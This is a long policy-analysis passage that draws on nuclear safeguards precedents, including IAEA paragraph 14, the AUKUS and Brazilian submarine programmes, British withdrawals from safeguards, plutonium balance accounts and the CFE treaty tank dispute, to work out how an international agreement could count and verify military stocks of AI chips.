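
States would probably ask to write off chips that were merely old. An obsolete chip is not irrecoverable in the nuclear sense, because its owner can switch it on again. The economic test is also less safe for chips than for nuclear waste. Repairing a broken GPU may cost more than buying a new one, but a state at its ceiling might pay for the repair anyway because it could not lawfully add another chip. Physical destruction is a safer test. Broken chips awaiting destruction could go into a category like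 the IAEA's retained waste, which leaves the area's active inventory but stays under safeguards.

An exemption for old or scattered chips would be reasonable if it had a national limit. The 16-H100 threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty applies to each cluster, with no limit on the number of smaller clusters. Ten thousand clusters of 15 H100s would put 150,000 chips outside the declared facilities. Blending would similarly have sent more of the contaminated soil to landfill. A nuclear-style exemption would cap the national total of exempt chips, and a verifier could add that cap to the maximum number of hidden chips.

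Repairs would make seals less useful for GPU racks than they are for reactor fuel. Inspectors could not leave a rack sealed for 18 months if technicians needed to open it every few weeks, and each replacement GPU would need its own entry in the accounting records.

Resale is simpler, because the accounts track chips by location. If a cloud company sells chips to another firm and the chips stay in the same hall, the balance does not change. A sale abroad would need confirmation from the receiving country, and if that country was outside the agreement, the chips could later return secretly.

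The IAEA also has to account for differences in power. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, but for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. So 100 kg of uranium enriched to 5% counts as 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight enriched to 90% counts as 81. H100-equivalents play a similar role for chips. The nuclear weightings have lasted since the 1960s because the physics has not changed, but a chip agreement would have to review its ceiling as software improved.

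Even good accounts cover only the material that a country declares. IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites until it emerged that some countries had undeclared material and activities elsewhere. In the 1990s the agency began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. A chip treaty would face the same problem from the start, because inspectors could account for every chip in the declared data halls while a secret data hall ran on chips that had never been recorded.

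## Submarine fuel in Australia and Brazil: inspected material for military use

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, is the nuclear rule most like a declared transfer of chips. Its procedure, formally called non-application of safeguards, lets a country without nuclear weapons take uranium that inspectors have been counting, load it into a submarine reactor and keep inspectors away from it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) forbids such countries to make nuclear weapons but leaves them free to use nuclear material for other military purposes. Unlike ordinary termination, which removes unusable material from the inspected inventory, non-application can cover material good enough for a bomb, and it lasts only as long as the military use.

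No country has completed such an arrangement. Rockwood (2021), in *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal*, notes that only Canada had invoked the paragraph. Canada opened talks in the late 1980s but then dropped its submarine project. Australia and Brazil are negotiating now, so the precedent is limited to the legal text and these negotiations.

### What paragraph 14 requires

Under clause (a), the state must tell the IAEA about the military activity and give two assurances. The first is that the use breaks no earlier promise. If a supplier sold the uranium for peaceful purposes only, for example, the state may not put it in a submarine. The second is that nobody will use the material in nuclear weapons while inspections are suspended.

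Clause (b) requires the state and the IAEA to make an arrangement that suspends inspections only while the material is in the military activity. The arrangement must identify, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which inspections are suspended. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its uninspected material, and of any exports of it.

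Under clause (c), each arrangement requires the agency's agreement, which it must give as promptly as possible. That agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity. Rockwood, who retired as a senior IAEA lawyer after 28 years there, concludes that the agency cannot demand information the state considers classified. The clause does not stop a state from volunteering more.

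The paragraph sets no limit on quantity, enrichment or duration. Unlike the exemptions for small quantities, it would let a navy remove tonnes of uranium from inspection. The IAEA would receive a running total, but the paragraph gives it no right to check that total once the fuel is in use.

Rockwood also reviewed the negotiating record from the early 1970s, which settles two points that the text leaves open. The drafters agreed that transport, storage, enrichment and reprocessing are not intrinsically military, so a state cannot exclude them from inspection even if the uranium is intended for naval use. They also meant the paragraph to cover material that had never been under safeguards, and they changed a draft that might have let a state avoid inspection by assigning uranium to the military as soon as it was produced. The IAEA's staff rejected a suggestion, made during the Canadian talks,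 that a transfer from one country's military to another's would fall outside the rules altogether.

### Two routes to a nuclear submarine

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a pact to supply Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. According to the IAEA director general's 2024 report on Australia, *Naval nuclear propulsion*, the country will first acquire complete submarines and then build its own around complete, welded power units from abroad. The navy expects the first Australian-built submarine in the early 2040s.

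Australia's submarine fuel will be weapons-grade uranium, and each reactor should run for about 33 years without refuelling, according to Rauf (2025) in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess it, so there will be few places in the country where anyone could remove uranium from the fuel. However, the uranium will come from the military programmes of nuclear-armed states, so the IAEA will have no earlier accounts to compare it with. Inspectors would have to record the supplier's figure for each sealed unit unless they could measure the fuel before it was welded in.

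Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks, according to the IAEA's companion report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Brazil's safeguards agreement also includes Argentina and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. Article 13 of that agreement is the counterpart of paragraph 14, but it explicitly mentions submarines and prototypes and provides for "special procedures" while they use nuclear material. Brazil will make its own fuel in plants that the IAEA and ABACC already inspect, so inspectors can follow the uranium until it enters the naval programme.

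The fuel is low-enriched (below 20% uranium-235), and nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. But Brazil has the enrichment plants to do that. Rauf expects each submarine to need at least three refuellings, and the IAEA would have to suspend and resume inspections each time. Brazil is also building a prototype reactor on land, which would be the first to use these procedures.

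Brazil's route is closer to moving chips out of an inspected data centre, because inspectors would know the material before it entered military use. Australia's route is more like receiving sealed servers as a gift from an ally's army.

### Where the talks stand

Neither Australia nor Brazil has finished negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia and the IAEA have been discussing advance notice, measurement before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts and when inspections resume. They held another round of talks in Australia in March 2026 but still had no agreement by 10 September. Rauf notes that under the AUKUS partners' treaty, no nuclear material can move to Australia until Australia and the IAEA reach an agreement.

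Brazil proposed its procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA answered that autumn with an outline of its own. Inspectors have since visited the prototype reactor during construction to check that it matches the declared design. In September 2024 they tested a procedure for doing this without seeing sensitive parts. Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) acknowledged that the technical talks had accelerated. In May 2026, however, Brazil's *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) still described consultations to develop the procedures. They are not urgently needed. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

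In September 2026, South Korea also gave the IAEA formal notice that it wanted to start talks on a safeguards arrangement, and it hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). Rauf (2026) had argued in February that South Korea was legally obliged to report its early submarine plans to the agency. On 18 November 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, had separate agenda items on Australia, Brazil and South Korea, according to the Australian Permanent Mission's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

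### The dispute over AUKUS

The Australian Permanent Mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026) promises, on behalf of the three AUKUS governments, measures that will let the IAEA meet its technical objectives "at all stages of the submarines' lifecycle". The agency would still be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material and that Australia had no undeclared material. This goes beyond paragraph 14, which suspends inspections during the longest stage, so the promise depends on voluntary measures that nobody outside the talks has seen.

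China has objected in circulars to IAEA members and under its own Board agenda item. It argues that nuclear-armed states have never before transferred tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, that paragraph 14 does not cover such a transfer, and that all member states should settle the matter together. The AUKUS governments replied through Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They say that the NPT permits transfers at any enrichment level for non-weapons purposes, and that states are entitled to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA in confidence. They call China's agenda item politically motivated.

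The AUKUS governments seem to have the better legal case. Paragraph 14 contains no limit on enrichment, and Rockwood reads the record as showing that it covers imported fuel. China's complaint about the process has more support. The governments say the finished arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action", but Rockwood finds the rules unclear on whether the Board must approve it. Rauf, a former IAEA official, objects that the Board has discussed naval propulsion for more than four years without a technical report on how non-application would work. He wants a forum open to all member states to agree on general principles, while each country negotiates its own details in private.

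Rauf is more concerned about losing what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. The record breaks when the fuel goes into a submarine, and the agency has to rebuild it decades later. When AUKUS was announced, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, worried less about Australia than about its imitators. A country that wanted a bomb could start a submarine programme, lawfully withdraw enriched uranium from inspection and make a weapon before inspections resumed. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) notes Australia's promise not to enrich uranium or make fuel, but a later applicant might refuse to make the same promise. Rockwood suggests testing any arrangement by changing the names of the countries and seeing whether it is still acceptable.

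Chip negotiators should apply the same test. Any rule for military data centres has to be one that Washington would accept for China's as well as its own.

### A fuel plant as a sealed box

Before the fuel reaches a submarine, someone has to make it, and the design of naval fuel is secret. Philippe (2014), in *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, looked for ways to keep as much of the process as possible under inspection. In another paper, *All at Sea?* (2014), Philippe took up Brazil's programme and the limits that military secrecy puts on inspectors. One proposal is to treat the fuel plant as a sealed box. Inspectors stay out of the production area, and they measure everything that goes in and everything that comes out:

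uranium inside = uranium at the start + received − shipped as fuel − shipped as scrap and waste

Measuring the incoming uranium is routine because it arrives in a standard form from a plant that inspectors already know. Finished fuel is harder to measure because the navy wants to hide its shape and layout. The operator could put the fuel in a closed container, and an instrument could probe the container with neutrons and display only the total amount of uranium-235. Scrap and waste also need measuring.

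Suppose a plant receives 500 kg of uranium-235 in a year and ships 480 kg in fuel and 15 kg in scrap. The remaining 5 kg should still be in the plant, stuck to machines or waiting for the next batch. But a 1% error in measuring what came in is also 5 kg, so inspectors can't conclude much from one year. If the same 5 kg stayed behind every year, it would reach 75 kg after 15 years, which is the amount of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as significant for a weapon. Inspectors could confirm that the 75 kg was there only if the operator emptied the plant, or covered the secret equipment and let them in.

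The method also depends on the excluded area having no unmonitored exits. If a truck can leave by a back gate, the calculation still gives the amount of uranium that should be inside, but the uranium may be somewhere else.

A closed military data centre could be a box of the same kind, with an exact count of chips at its door. In the example, 99% of the uranium leaves the fuel plant within the year, and inspectors can measure it again. But chips would stay in the data centre for years, so the count would give an upper limit on its contents and almost no chance to test whether the chips were still there.

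### Once the fuel is in the reactor

When a submarine goes to sea, inspectors no longer know where its fuel is. They also gradually lose track of how much is left, because the reactor burns uranium-235 and the navy keeps its power history secret. When the core comes out, it will contain less uranium than went in, and inspectors will need an independent way to judge whether the difference matches what the reactor should have burned.

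In *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, Cogswell and Huber (2021) call safeguards on fuel aboard a working submarine an unsolved problem, because the obvious methods would take civilian inspectors inside the reactor compartment. They propose instead measuring antineutrinos, particles that pass through a hull almost unhindered. Radioactive cerium and ruthenium in the used fuel keep producing them for months after a reactor shuts down. Cogswell and Huber calculate that a detector of about 100 kg could confirm between patrols that the core was still in place, and one of about 10 tonnes could show whether anyone had changed its enrichment. A new core that had never run would not produce this signal, so inspectors would need seals until the first patrol.

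Rauf suggests checking the reactor compartment in port with ultrasound or radiography to see whether anyone has opened it. He also suggests that inspectors measure the fuel before loading and keep seals and cameras on the power unit until it is in the submarine. For Australia, that would require Britain or the United States to admit inspectors to its naval fuel plants, which neither government has to do.

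Even without these methods, removing a core in secret would be very difficult. The crew would have to dock the submarine, cut into the hull and lift out intensely radioactive fuel using heavy shielding. The submarine would be out of service for months, and satellites could see it in the dock. The state would then need a chemical plant to recover the uranium. An attack submarine's core may hold half a tonne of weapons-grade uranium, enough for well over a dozen bombs. Much of the assurance in the Australian case comes from the difficulty of removing this material secretly, and very little comes from paragraph 14.

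### Paragraph 14 rewritten for chips

Adapted as closely as possible, the paragraph might read:

- (a) Before moving chips into the excluded inventory, the state lists them and confirms that no licence or contract reserves them for civilian use. It promises not to use them for AI work that the treaty bans.
- (b) The state and the inspectorate make an arrangement under which inspections stop only while the chips are in military use. The state reports the total number, models and H100-equivalents of its excluded chips, and any that it sends abroad. Inspections resume as soon as a chip returns to civilian use.
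- (c) The inspectorate must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedure and reporting. It may not rule on the military activity or require classified knowledge of it.

The first assurance in clause (a) would be easy to apply to chips. A chip registry could record that an export licence bars military use of a particular GPU, and inspectors would refuse to mark that GPU as excluded.

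The promise not to do banned work would be much weaker than its nuclear counterpart. To make a bomb, a state has to take uranium out of the reactor programme, and that uranium will be missing when the accounts resume. A GPU used for six months to train a banned model, however, comes back with the same identity and the same performance. Inspectors could count every returning chip correctly and still not know how it had been used, so the rule could limit how much computing power the military had but not what it did with it.

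The words "only while" in clause (b) depend on clear start and end dates. A submarine core has them, about 33 years apart. Chips can change from civilian to military use when a technician moves a cable, as with Venado, so the start date would have to be the moment when inspectors lose access.

If the drafters' view of transport and storage applied to chips, those in an army warehouse would stay open to inspection until someone installed them at the closed site. More importantly, making, packaging and testing chips would never count as military activities, even if an army bought the whole output, so a state could not hide a chip plant by declaring it a military site. If the rule also applied to chips from the moment of production, as it does to material, it would cover those that go straight from the factory to a weapons laboratory.

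The most useful part of paragraph 14 is the duty to report totals, because it applies to the whole uninspected stock and not just to the latest withdrawal. Australia's total should also be easy to follow. The country has no uninspected naval fuel today, so the account starts at zero, and eight submarines means eight cores. A military with AI chips already has an opening stock of unknown size, which paragraph 14 was not designed to handle. It would also make far more transfers. Venado alone would have needed 2,560 entries. Negotiating each transfer separately would be unworkable, so one standing arrangement would have to cover them all, with a list of chips for each transfer.

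Resumed inspections would be harder to enforce for chips than for fuel because chips can be moved faster. A state at a ceiling of 100,000 chips could send 20,000 old ones to a commercial hall, where inspectors would verify them and subtract them from the military total. The army could then take in 20,000 new chips and truck the old ones back that night, leaving 120,000 at the base. Doing the same with submarine cores would take months in dock. Inspectors would discover that the 20,000 chips were gone only when they failed to answer the next challenge, so inspectors would need to send challenges daily, at least to recently returned chips. By the time they found out, the state would already have the extra computing power, and inspectors would have no right to enter the base to look for it.

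A defence ministry may object to clause (c) on the grounds that the number of its GPUs is classified. The nuclear text requires the state to report the total quantity and composition anyway. A chip agreement should likewise state that the national total is never secret, even if the chips' locations and workloads are. A single national figure would reveal less than a figure for each base.

The parties would also have to write the ceiling on military chips into the agreement themselves. An inspectorate bound by clause (c) could not refuse a transfer on the grounds that the military already had too many chips, and its duty to agree promptly would make it hard to delay one. It should be able to withhold agreement only if it has not yet counted the chips on the list.

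## British withdrawals from safeguards and the unverified military stock

Australia and Brazil need an arrangement with the IAEA before they can take uranium out of inspection, but Britain, which has nuclear weapons, only has to give notice. It has given notice hundreds of times since 1979 while keeping its weapons stock closed to inspectors, so its withdrawals are a real example of declared transfers into an excluded inventory.

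### Notice without permission

The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. In 1967 Japan and several European governments objected that this would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, the United States and Britain responded by offering to accept inspections of their own civil activities. *BREXATOM* (2019) recounts that Britain's offer led to the first such agreement, which took effect in August 1978. The agreement also included Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors.

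Britain needed a new agreement when it left Euratom, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024) contains the text in force since 31 December 2020. Britain gives the IAEA a list of facilities that hold civil nuclear material and accepts inspections there "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". For those reasons, it may remove a facility from the list at any time or withdraw material from a facility that remains listed. It must tell the agency in advance, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period and gives the agency no power to refuse. If the material returns to civil use, Britain reports it within 30 days of the end of that month.

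Domestic law is stricter. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* require an operator to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, 14 days' notice of a withdrawal and get its written consent. The body approving each withdrawal is therefore part of the state making it.

Britain also has fewer duties than paragraph 14 would place on Australia. It does not have to report the total of its uninspected material or promise to keep withdrawn material out of weapons. Its opening report to the IAEA covered only the listed facilities. The agency therefore learns what leaves the inspected inventory but has no military total to add it to.

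The agency inspects only a few of the facilities on the list, because inspecting all the eligible American and British ones would have doubled its safeguards budget. When the American agreement took effect in 1980, the US list had more than 200 facilities, and the agency began full inspections at three. A chip inspectorate with a small budget could likewise visit data halls in rotation, as long as it counted the chips in a hall before any left for a military site.

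### What Britain has taken out

By July 1998 Britain had notified 591 withdrawals from safeguards, according to *HC Deb 29 July 1998 vol 317 cc357-8W* (1998) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. An MP had asked how many were permanent and how much material they involved. The minister gave no figures for either, but replied that most were temporary or involved items such as radiation shielding and small research samples. According to an earlier answer, in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 February 1994 vol 236 c617W* (1994), plutonium had featured in 70 notifications, all for small samples or temporary transfers, with no net loss from the inspected stock.

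In its 1998 defence review, the government promised to limit future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives and to publish information about them. The defence secretary refused to publish details before each withdrawal but agreed to publish them every year (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 July 1998 vol 317 c40W*, 1998). Both commitments are policy rather than terms of the safeguards agreement, so a later government could drop them without breaking any promise to the IAEA.

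The published withdrawals have been tiny or harmless. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)* lists 26 notifications covering 408 kg of depleted uranium, the dense metal left over from enrichment, in shielded containers that defence sites borrowed while they replaced old radioactive sources. The other withdrawals that year came to a few grams of uranium and less than a milligram of plutonium. One of the larger plutonium withdrawals, in ONR's *Withdrawals for 2022 (from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2022)*, was 43.85 grams, about half a percent of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

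Because the containers return to safeguards, adding up the annual withdrawal figures would overstate how much uranium the military has kept. A state that published its chip withdrawals would need to publish returns too. Otherwise, a few hundred servers withdrawn and returned repeatedly could look like a build-up of thousands.

Britain has moved much more plutonium into safeguards than it has withdrawn. In July and August 1998 it placed about 4.1 tonnes under safeguards, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 March 2000 vol 346 cc104-5W* (2000). That was more than its entire weapons stock of 3.5 tonnes.

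The withdrawal notices also omitted the main supply of plutonium to the weapons programme. Sellafield separated plutonium from used reactor fuel and sent it to Aldermaston, where Britain makes its warhead components. The delivery figures in the UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* add up to about 1.8 tonnes between April 1979 and March 1994. Some of this was old material that Aldermaston had sent back for recovery, but subtracting everything it returned still leaves more than a tonne. Over almost the same period, the notices recorded no net withdrawal of plutonium. The plutonium must therefore have come from military reactors and stocks that were never under inspection, so no withdrawal was needed.

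Likewise, a chip agreement that required notice only when chips left an inspected hall would not account for chips that an army bought directly from a server maker.

### When material becomes military

Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, which the European Commission quotes in a proposal for new regulations, safeguards "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements". This exemption covers material that is being specially processed for defence, or that is in a military establishment after such processing. A government cannot remove uranium from inspection just by planning to use it in a warhead one day.

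In practice, the material's location has sometimes mattered more than its use. Aldermaston, a military site, also made fuel for civil research reactors. After 1973, Euratom's safeguards did not cover the plutonium for that work, because inspectors might have learned secrets about the rest of the site.

Special processing would be a poor test of whether a chip is military, because an army can use a commercial GPU unmodified. Location is a more practical test, but it would also capture chips with no military purpose, such as those in a base hospital or a contractor's test room. It would be safest to count every chip inside a closed site as excluded, whatever its owner says it is for. Civil work at those sites would then use up part of the military's ceiling, giving the state a reason to do that work elsewhere.

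### Three accounts of military plutonium

Even if a state reported every transfer, inspectors would not know how large its military stock was to begin with. The United States and Britain have both tried to reconstruct the history of their military plutonium, with full access to their own records.

The United States published an account of its plutonium in 1996 and updated it in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). Britain published its account in 2000. Each uses the same balance as nuclear inspectors to compare the stock implied by the government's records with the stock the government says it holds.

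| Account | Acquired (tonnes) | Removed | Stock implied by the books | Actual stock | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to September 1994 | 111.4 | 9.2 | 102.3 | 99.5 | 2.8 |
| United States, to September 2009 | 111.7 | 14.0 | 97.8 | 95.4 | 2.4 |
| Britain, to March 1999 | 16.83 | 13.61 | 3.22 | 3.51 | −0.29 |

The American book figures include an extra 0.1 tonnes for classified transactions and rounding. American government production reactors made 103.4 tonnes of the total, and most of the rest came from abroad or from US industry. The British figures cover plutonium entering and leaving Aldermaston, not national production. The surviving records were not detailed enough for the auditors to trace the material back through the reactors and reprocessing plants.

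The gaps are small as a share of everything acquired (2.5% and 2.1% for the United States and 1.7% for Britain), but 2.4 tonnes is 300 times the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

There is no sign that anyone stole the unaccounted-for plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, attributes the difference to material stuck in equipment, poor measurements of waste, spills and recording errors. About 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurement was cruder, and the plants that handled the most plutonium had the largest gaps. That pattern fits measurement error better than theft, although the department says it would be imprudent to rule out theft as the cause of a small difference.

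Later work supports this explanation. When contractors emptied and closed plants at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington State, they recovered 0.4 tonnes of plutonium previously counted as missing. The department also raised its estimate of the plutonium in waste from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. New waste accounts for 4.4 tonnes of the increase, and most of the rest comes from better estimates of old waste. The department now thinks that understated waste explains a large part of the remaining gap. An outside estimate, in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, is 12.7 tonnes, which exceeds the official figure by more than the total amount unaccounted for.

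Britain, by contrast, has more plutonium in stock than its records can explain. This eases concern about theft but makes it harder to verify a ceiling from transfer records. An outsider who correctly calculated the stock from every surviving record would have arrived at 3.22 tonnes, about 8% below the true figure. Under a ceiling of 3.3 tonnes, Britain would have appeared to comply while exceeding the limit.

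Incomplete old records are the likely cause of the discrepancy. The early source documents for Sellafield's transfers no longer exist, and the records don't identify the sites that supplied 0.37 tonnes of Aldermaston's acquisitions. In the Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the government concluded that no state would ever account with complete accuracy for all the material it had made for military purposes. It still considered the accounting worthwhile as a test of whether the declared stock was consistent with past production.

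The stock figures also depend on trust. The Ministry of Defence audits and physically checks Britain's military plutonium, but no international inspector has confirmed the figure of 3.51 tonnes.

### A wrong start stays wrong

Suppose a state declares an opening stock of 100,000 chips but has 150,000. Over the next five years, inspectors correctly count 400,000 chips entering its military sites and 50,000 leaving. They calculate a stock of 450,000, but the true stock is 500,000. The error is still 50,000 because the counted transfers change both totals by the same amount.

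The error shrinks from a third of the stock to a tenth, but the state has still exceeded a ceiling of 450,000 by 50,000 while appearing to comply exactly.

If the state had to list serial numbers at the start, a chip leaving a base that was neither on the list nor recorded as transferred in would expose the false declaration. But a careful state would return only listed chips, so inspectors might never discover the other 50,000.

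### Finding the opening stock of chips

Purchase records are the obvious place to start, and they should be better for chips than for plutonium. The worst plutonium records date from the 1940s to the 1960s, while most AI chips are only a few years old and their sellers have electronic invoices. The British audit relied mainly on Sellafield's accounts, which were good throughout, because Aldermaston's early receipts were incomplete. A chip audit could likewise rely mainly on the deliveries recorded by Nvidia and the server makers, and check them against the army's receipts where the army will show them.

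Some chips will have no useful invoice. An intelligence agency may have bought them through a front company, or a civilian laboratory may have handed them over before anyone recorded such transfers. Estimates from factory output can set an upper limit on the number of these chips, but that limit also includes chips hidden outside the military.

Unrecorded scrapping causes the opposite error. If an army shredded 20,000 old GPUs before the agreement and kept no proof, its purchase records would overstate its stock by 20,000. The American waste estimates were still changing decades after the waste was buried, which suggests that disposal may be the worst-documented part of the account. A state that expects to sign an agreement has good reason to start keeping scrapped chips, or at least their serial-numbered parts.

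A one-time count would resolve more uncertainty than either method. Inspectors would visit each declared military site once and record its chips. All movement between sites would have to stop during the count, or the state could move chips from a base not yet inspected to one already inspected. South Africa is a partial precedent. When it gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA verified its opening declaration, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considers historical accounting crucial to that work. But South Africa was closing its programme, whereas a state with military data centres would be admitting inspectors to sites it planned to keep using.

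A count gives a minimum, because inspectors can be sure only of the chips they saw. Good sales records give an approximate maximum. If inspectors counted 180,000 chips and sellers had delivered 210,000 to the military, the opening stock would probably lie between the two. A cautious verifier would use 210,000 until the state accounted for the other 30,000. If the count exceeded the sales records, as it did for British plutonium, the verifier would know that the records were incomplete and could not be used as a maximum.

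### What the figures would reveal

Britain gave up very little secrecy by publishing annual notices of its withdrawals, because grams of plutonium and borrowed containers reveal nothing about the strength of its deterrent. In 2000 a minister even named the five civil suppliers and the four defence establishments that had received material, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 January 2000 vol 342 cc485-6W* (2000). Publishing chip withdrawals would reveal more, because they could be a large part of a military's new computing power.

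The disclosure would probably still be acceptable. A notice for 5,000 GPUs need not name the base or say what the chips will be used for, and the seller, the former operator and perhaps foreign intelligence agencies would already know that the chips had gone. A state could follow the British practice of giving inspectors advance notice and publishing only annual totals.

A total for the whole stock is more sensitive. An analyst given a figure of 200,000 H100-equivalents could calculate that the military might perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day training run, assuming H100s that ran at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is standard for training. The analyst could then estimate an upper limit on the size of the model, though not what the military was training it to do. A breakdown by chip model would also show how much of the stock was ageing or depended on a foreign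 supplier.

The total could also expose other secrets when combined with what rivals already know. If satellite images showed enough power and cooling for 150,000 H100-equivalents at known bases, rivals who saw a published total of 200,000 would know to look for the other 50,000. For a similar reason, Britain kept reactor-grade plutonium out of inspection even though it never needed that plutonium for weapons. Outsiders who knew the amount could have estimated how much weapons-grade plutonium the same reactors had made.

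States may also want to keep others uncertain about their capabilities, which the UK Government acknowledges was why it had protected stockpile information. It changed this policy after the Cold War, and by the time it published its plutonium account it had stopped making plutonium for weapons. American production had also ended, and the production total is the same in both US accounts. Both governments were therefore disclosing old stocks that were no longer growing. A military that was competing with a rival and doubling its computing power every year or so would reveal much more current information by publishing a similar account.

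One compromise is to give the total to the inspectorate alone. Rivals would hear only whether the stock was below the ceiling, and they would have to trust the inspectorate to keep the number secret and to report a breach. The British agreement already forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to other states, and lets it publish summaries only with Britain's consent. Another option is to round the total, though rounding to the nearest 50,000 could make it wrong by up to 25,000 even if the state was honest.

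A state that refused even this could deposit a sealed list of its chips on the first day. Inspectors would hold a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. They could not enforce a ceiling while the list stayed sealed, but if the state later opened it, they could confirm that nobody had changed the opening stock figures to fit the limit.

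## Tanks and missile launchers that left the treaty count

A sealed list can stop a state from changing its opening figures, but the state can still lower its total later by claiming that some of its chips no longer count. Similar claims led to two arms control disputes. In 1990 the Soviet Union put army tanks under naval command and said that a treaty on land forces did not cover them. Under a later nuclear treaty, the United States altered submarine launch tubes and bombers and then left them out of its total. In both disputes, the other side knew that the weapons existed and roughly where they were, so the governments argued mainly about the counting rules.

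### What the 1990 treaty counted

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, limited heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories belonged to NATO or the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could have more than about a third of the two alliances' combined total, which for tanks meant 13,300. The Soviet Union had accepted a limit of 13,150 tanks in a deal with its allies.

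The counting rule, Article III, covers every such weapon in the area, with some exceptions. States did not have to count weapons that were still in production, were used only for research, belonged to historical collections, or were awaiting export or disposal. They could also leave out weapons that crossed the area within seven days and armoured vehicles held by internal security forces.

The treaty limited some of these exceptions to prevent abuse. Decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal could not exceed 1% of a country's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. If a country reported unusually many excepted weapons in more than two annual reports in a row, the others could ask it to explain. A chip agreement would need similar exceptions for chips on trucks or in repair shops, and could include the same seven-day limit and duty to explain.

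A surplus weapon left the count only after its owner had carried out a set procedure and notified the other parties. Usually the owner had to destroy it, though a country could convert up to 750 tanks into bulldozers, cranes and other civilian vehicles. The host could not refuse inspectors who wanted to watch. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, note that inspectors could record serial numbers or put their own marks on the weapons beforehand and check them afterwards.

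### Three divisions that joined the navy

The signatories exchanged figures when they signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. The Soviet figures omitted more than 6,000 weapons in the treaty area, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. In February 1991 Moscow agreed to count some of them, including those of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training organisation, but it still left out almost 5,500.

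Koulik and Kokoski trace the dispute to three motorised rifle divisions that the Soviet Union had transferred from the army to coastal defence. Other uncounted weapons belonged to the naval infantry (marines), the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operated nuclear missiles) and civil defence units. *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives figures for three of these forces, which held nearly all of the disputed weapons.

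| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

A deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff argued that naval forces had never been a subject of the treaty talks, and said the transfers had begun in 1987 to protect the coast against NATO's stronger navies. The argument had some basis, since the mandate for the talks covered only ground, air and air defence forces, and the signatories had dealt with land-based naval aircraft in a separate declaration. But under Article III, tanks are counted by type and location, and coastal defence is not among the exceptions. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the Soviet reading.

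In December 1990 the American negotiator, R. James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister in Moscow that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body". *Over my dead body!*, a chapter in an official American history, takes its title from the remark and recounts what followed. On 14 February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. When the Soviet foreign minister asked Baker in March to reconsider, Baker replied that of the 22 signatories, "only one has changed the rules".

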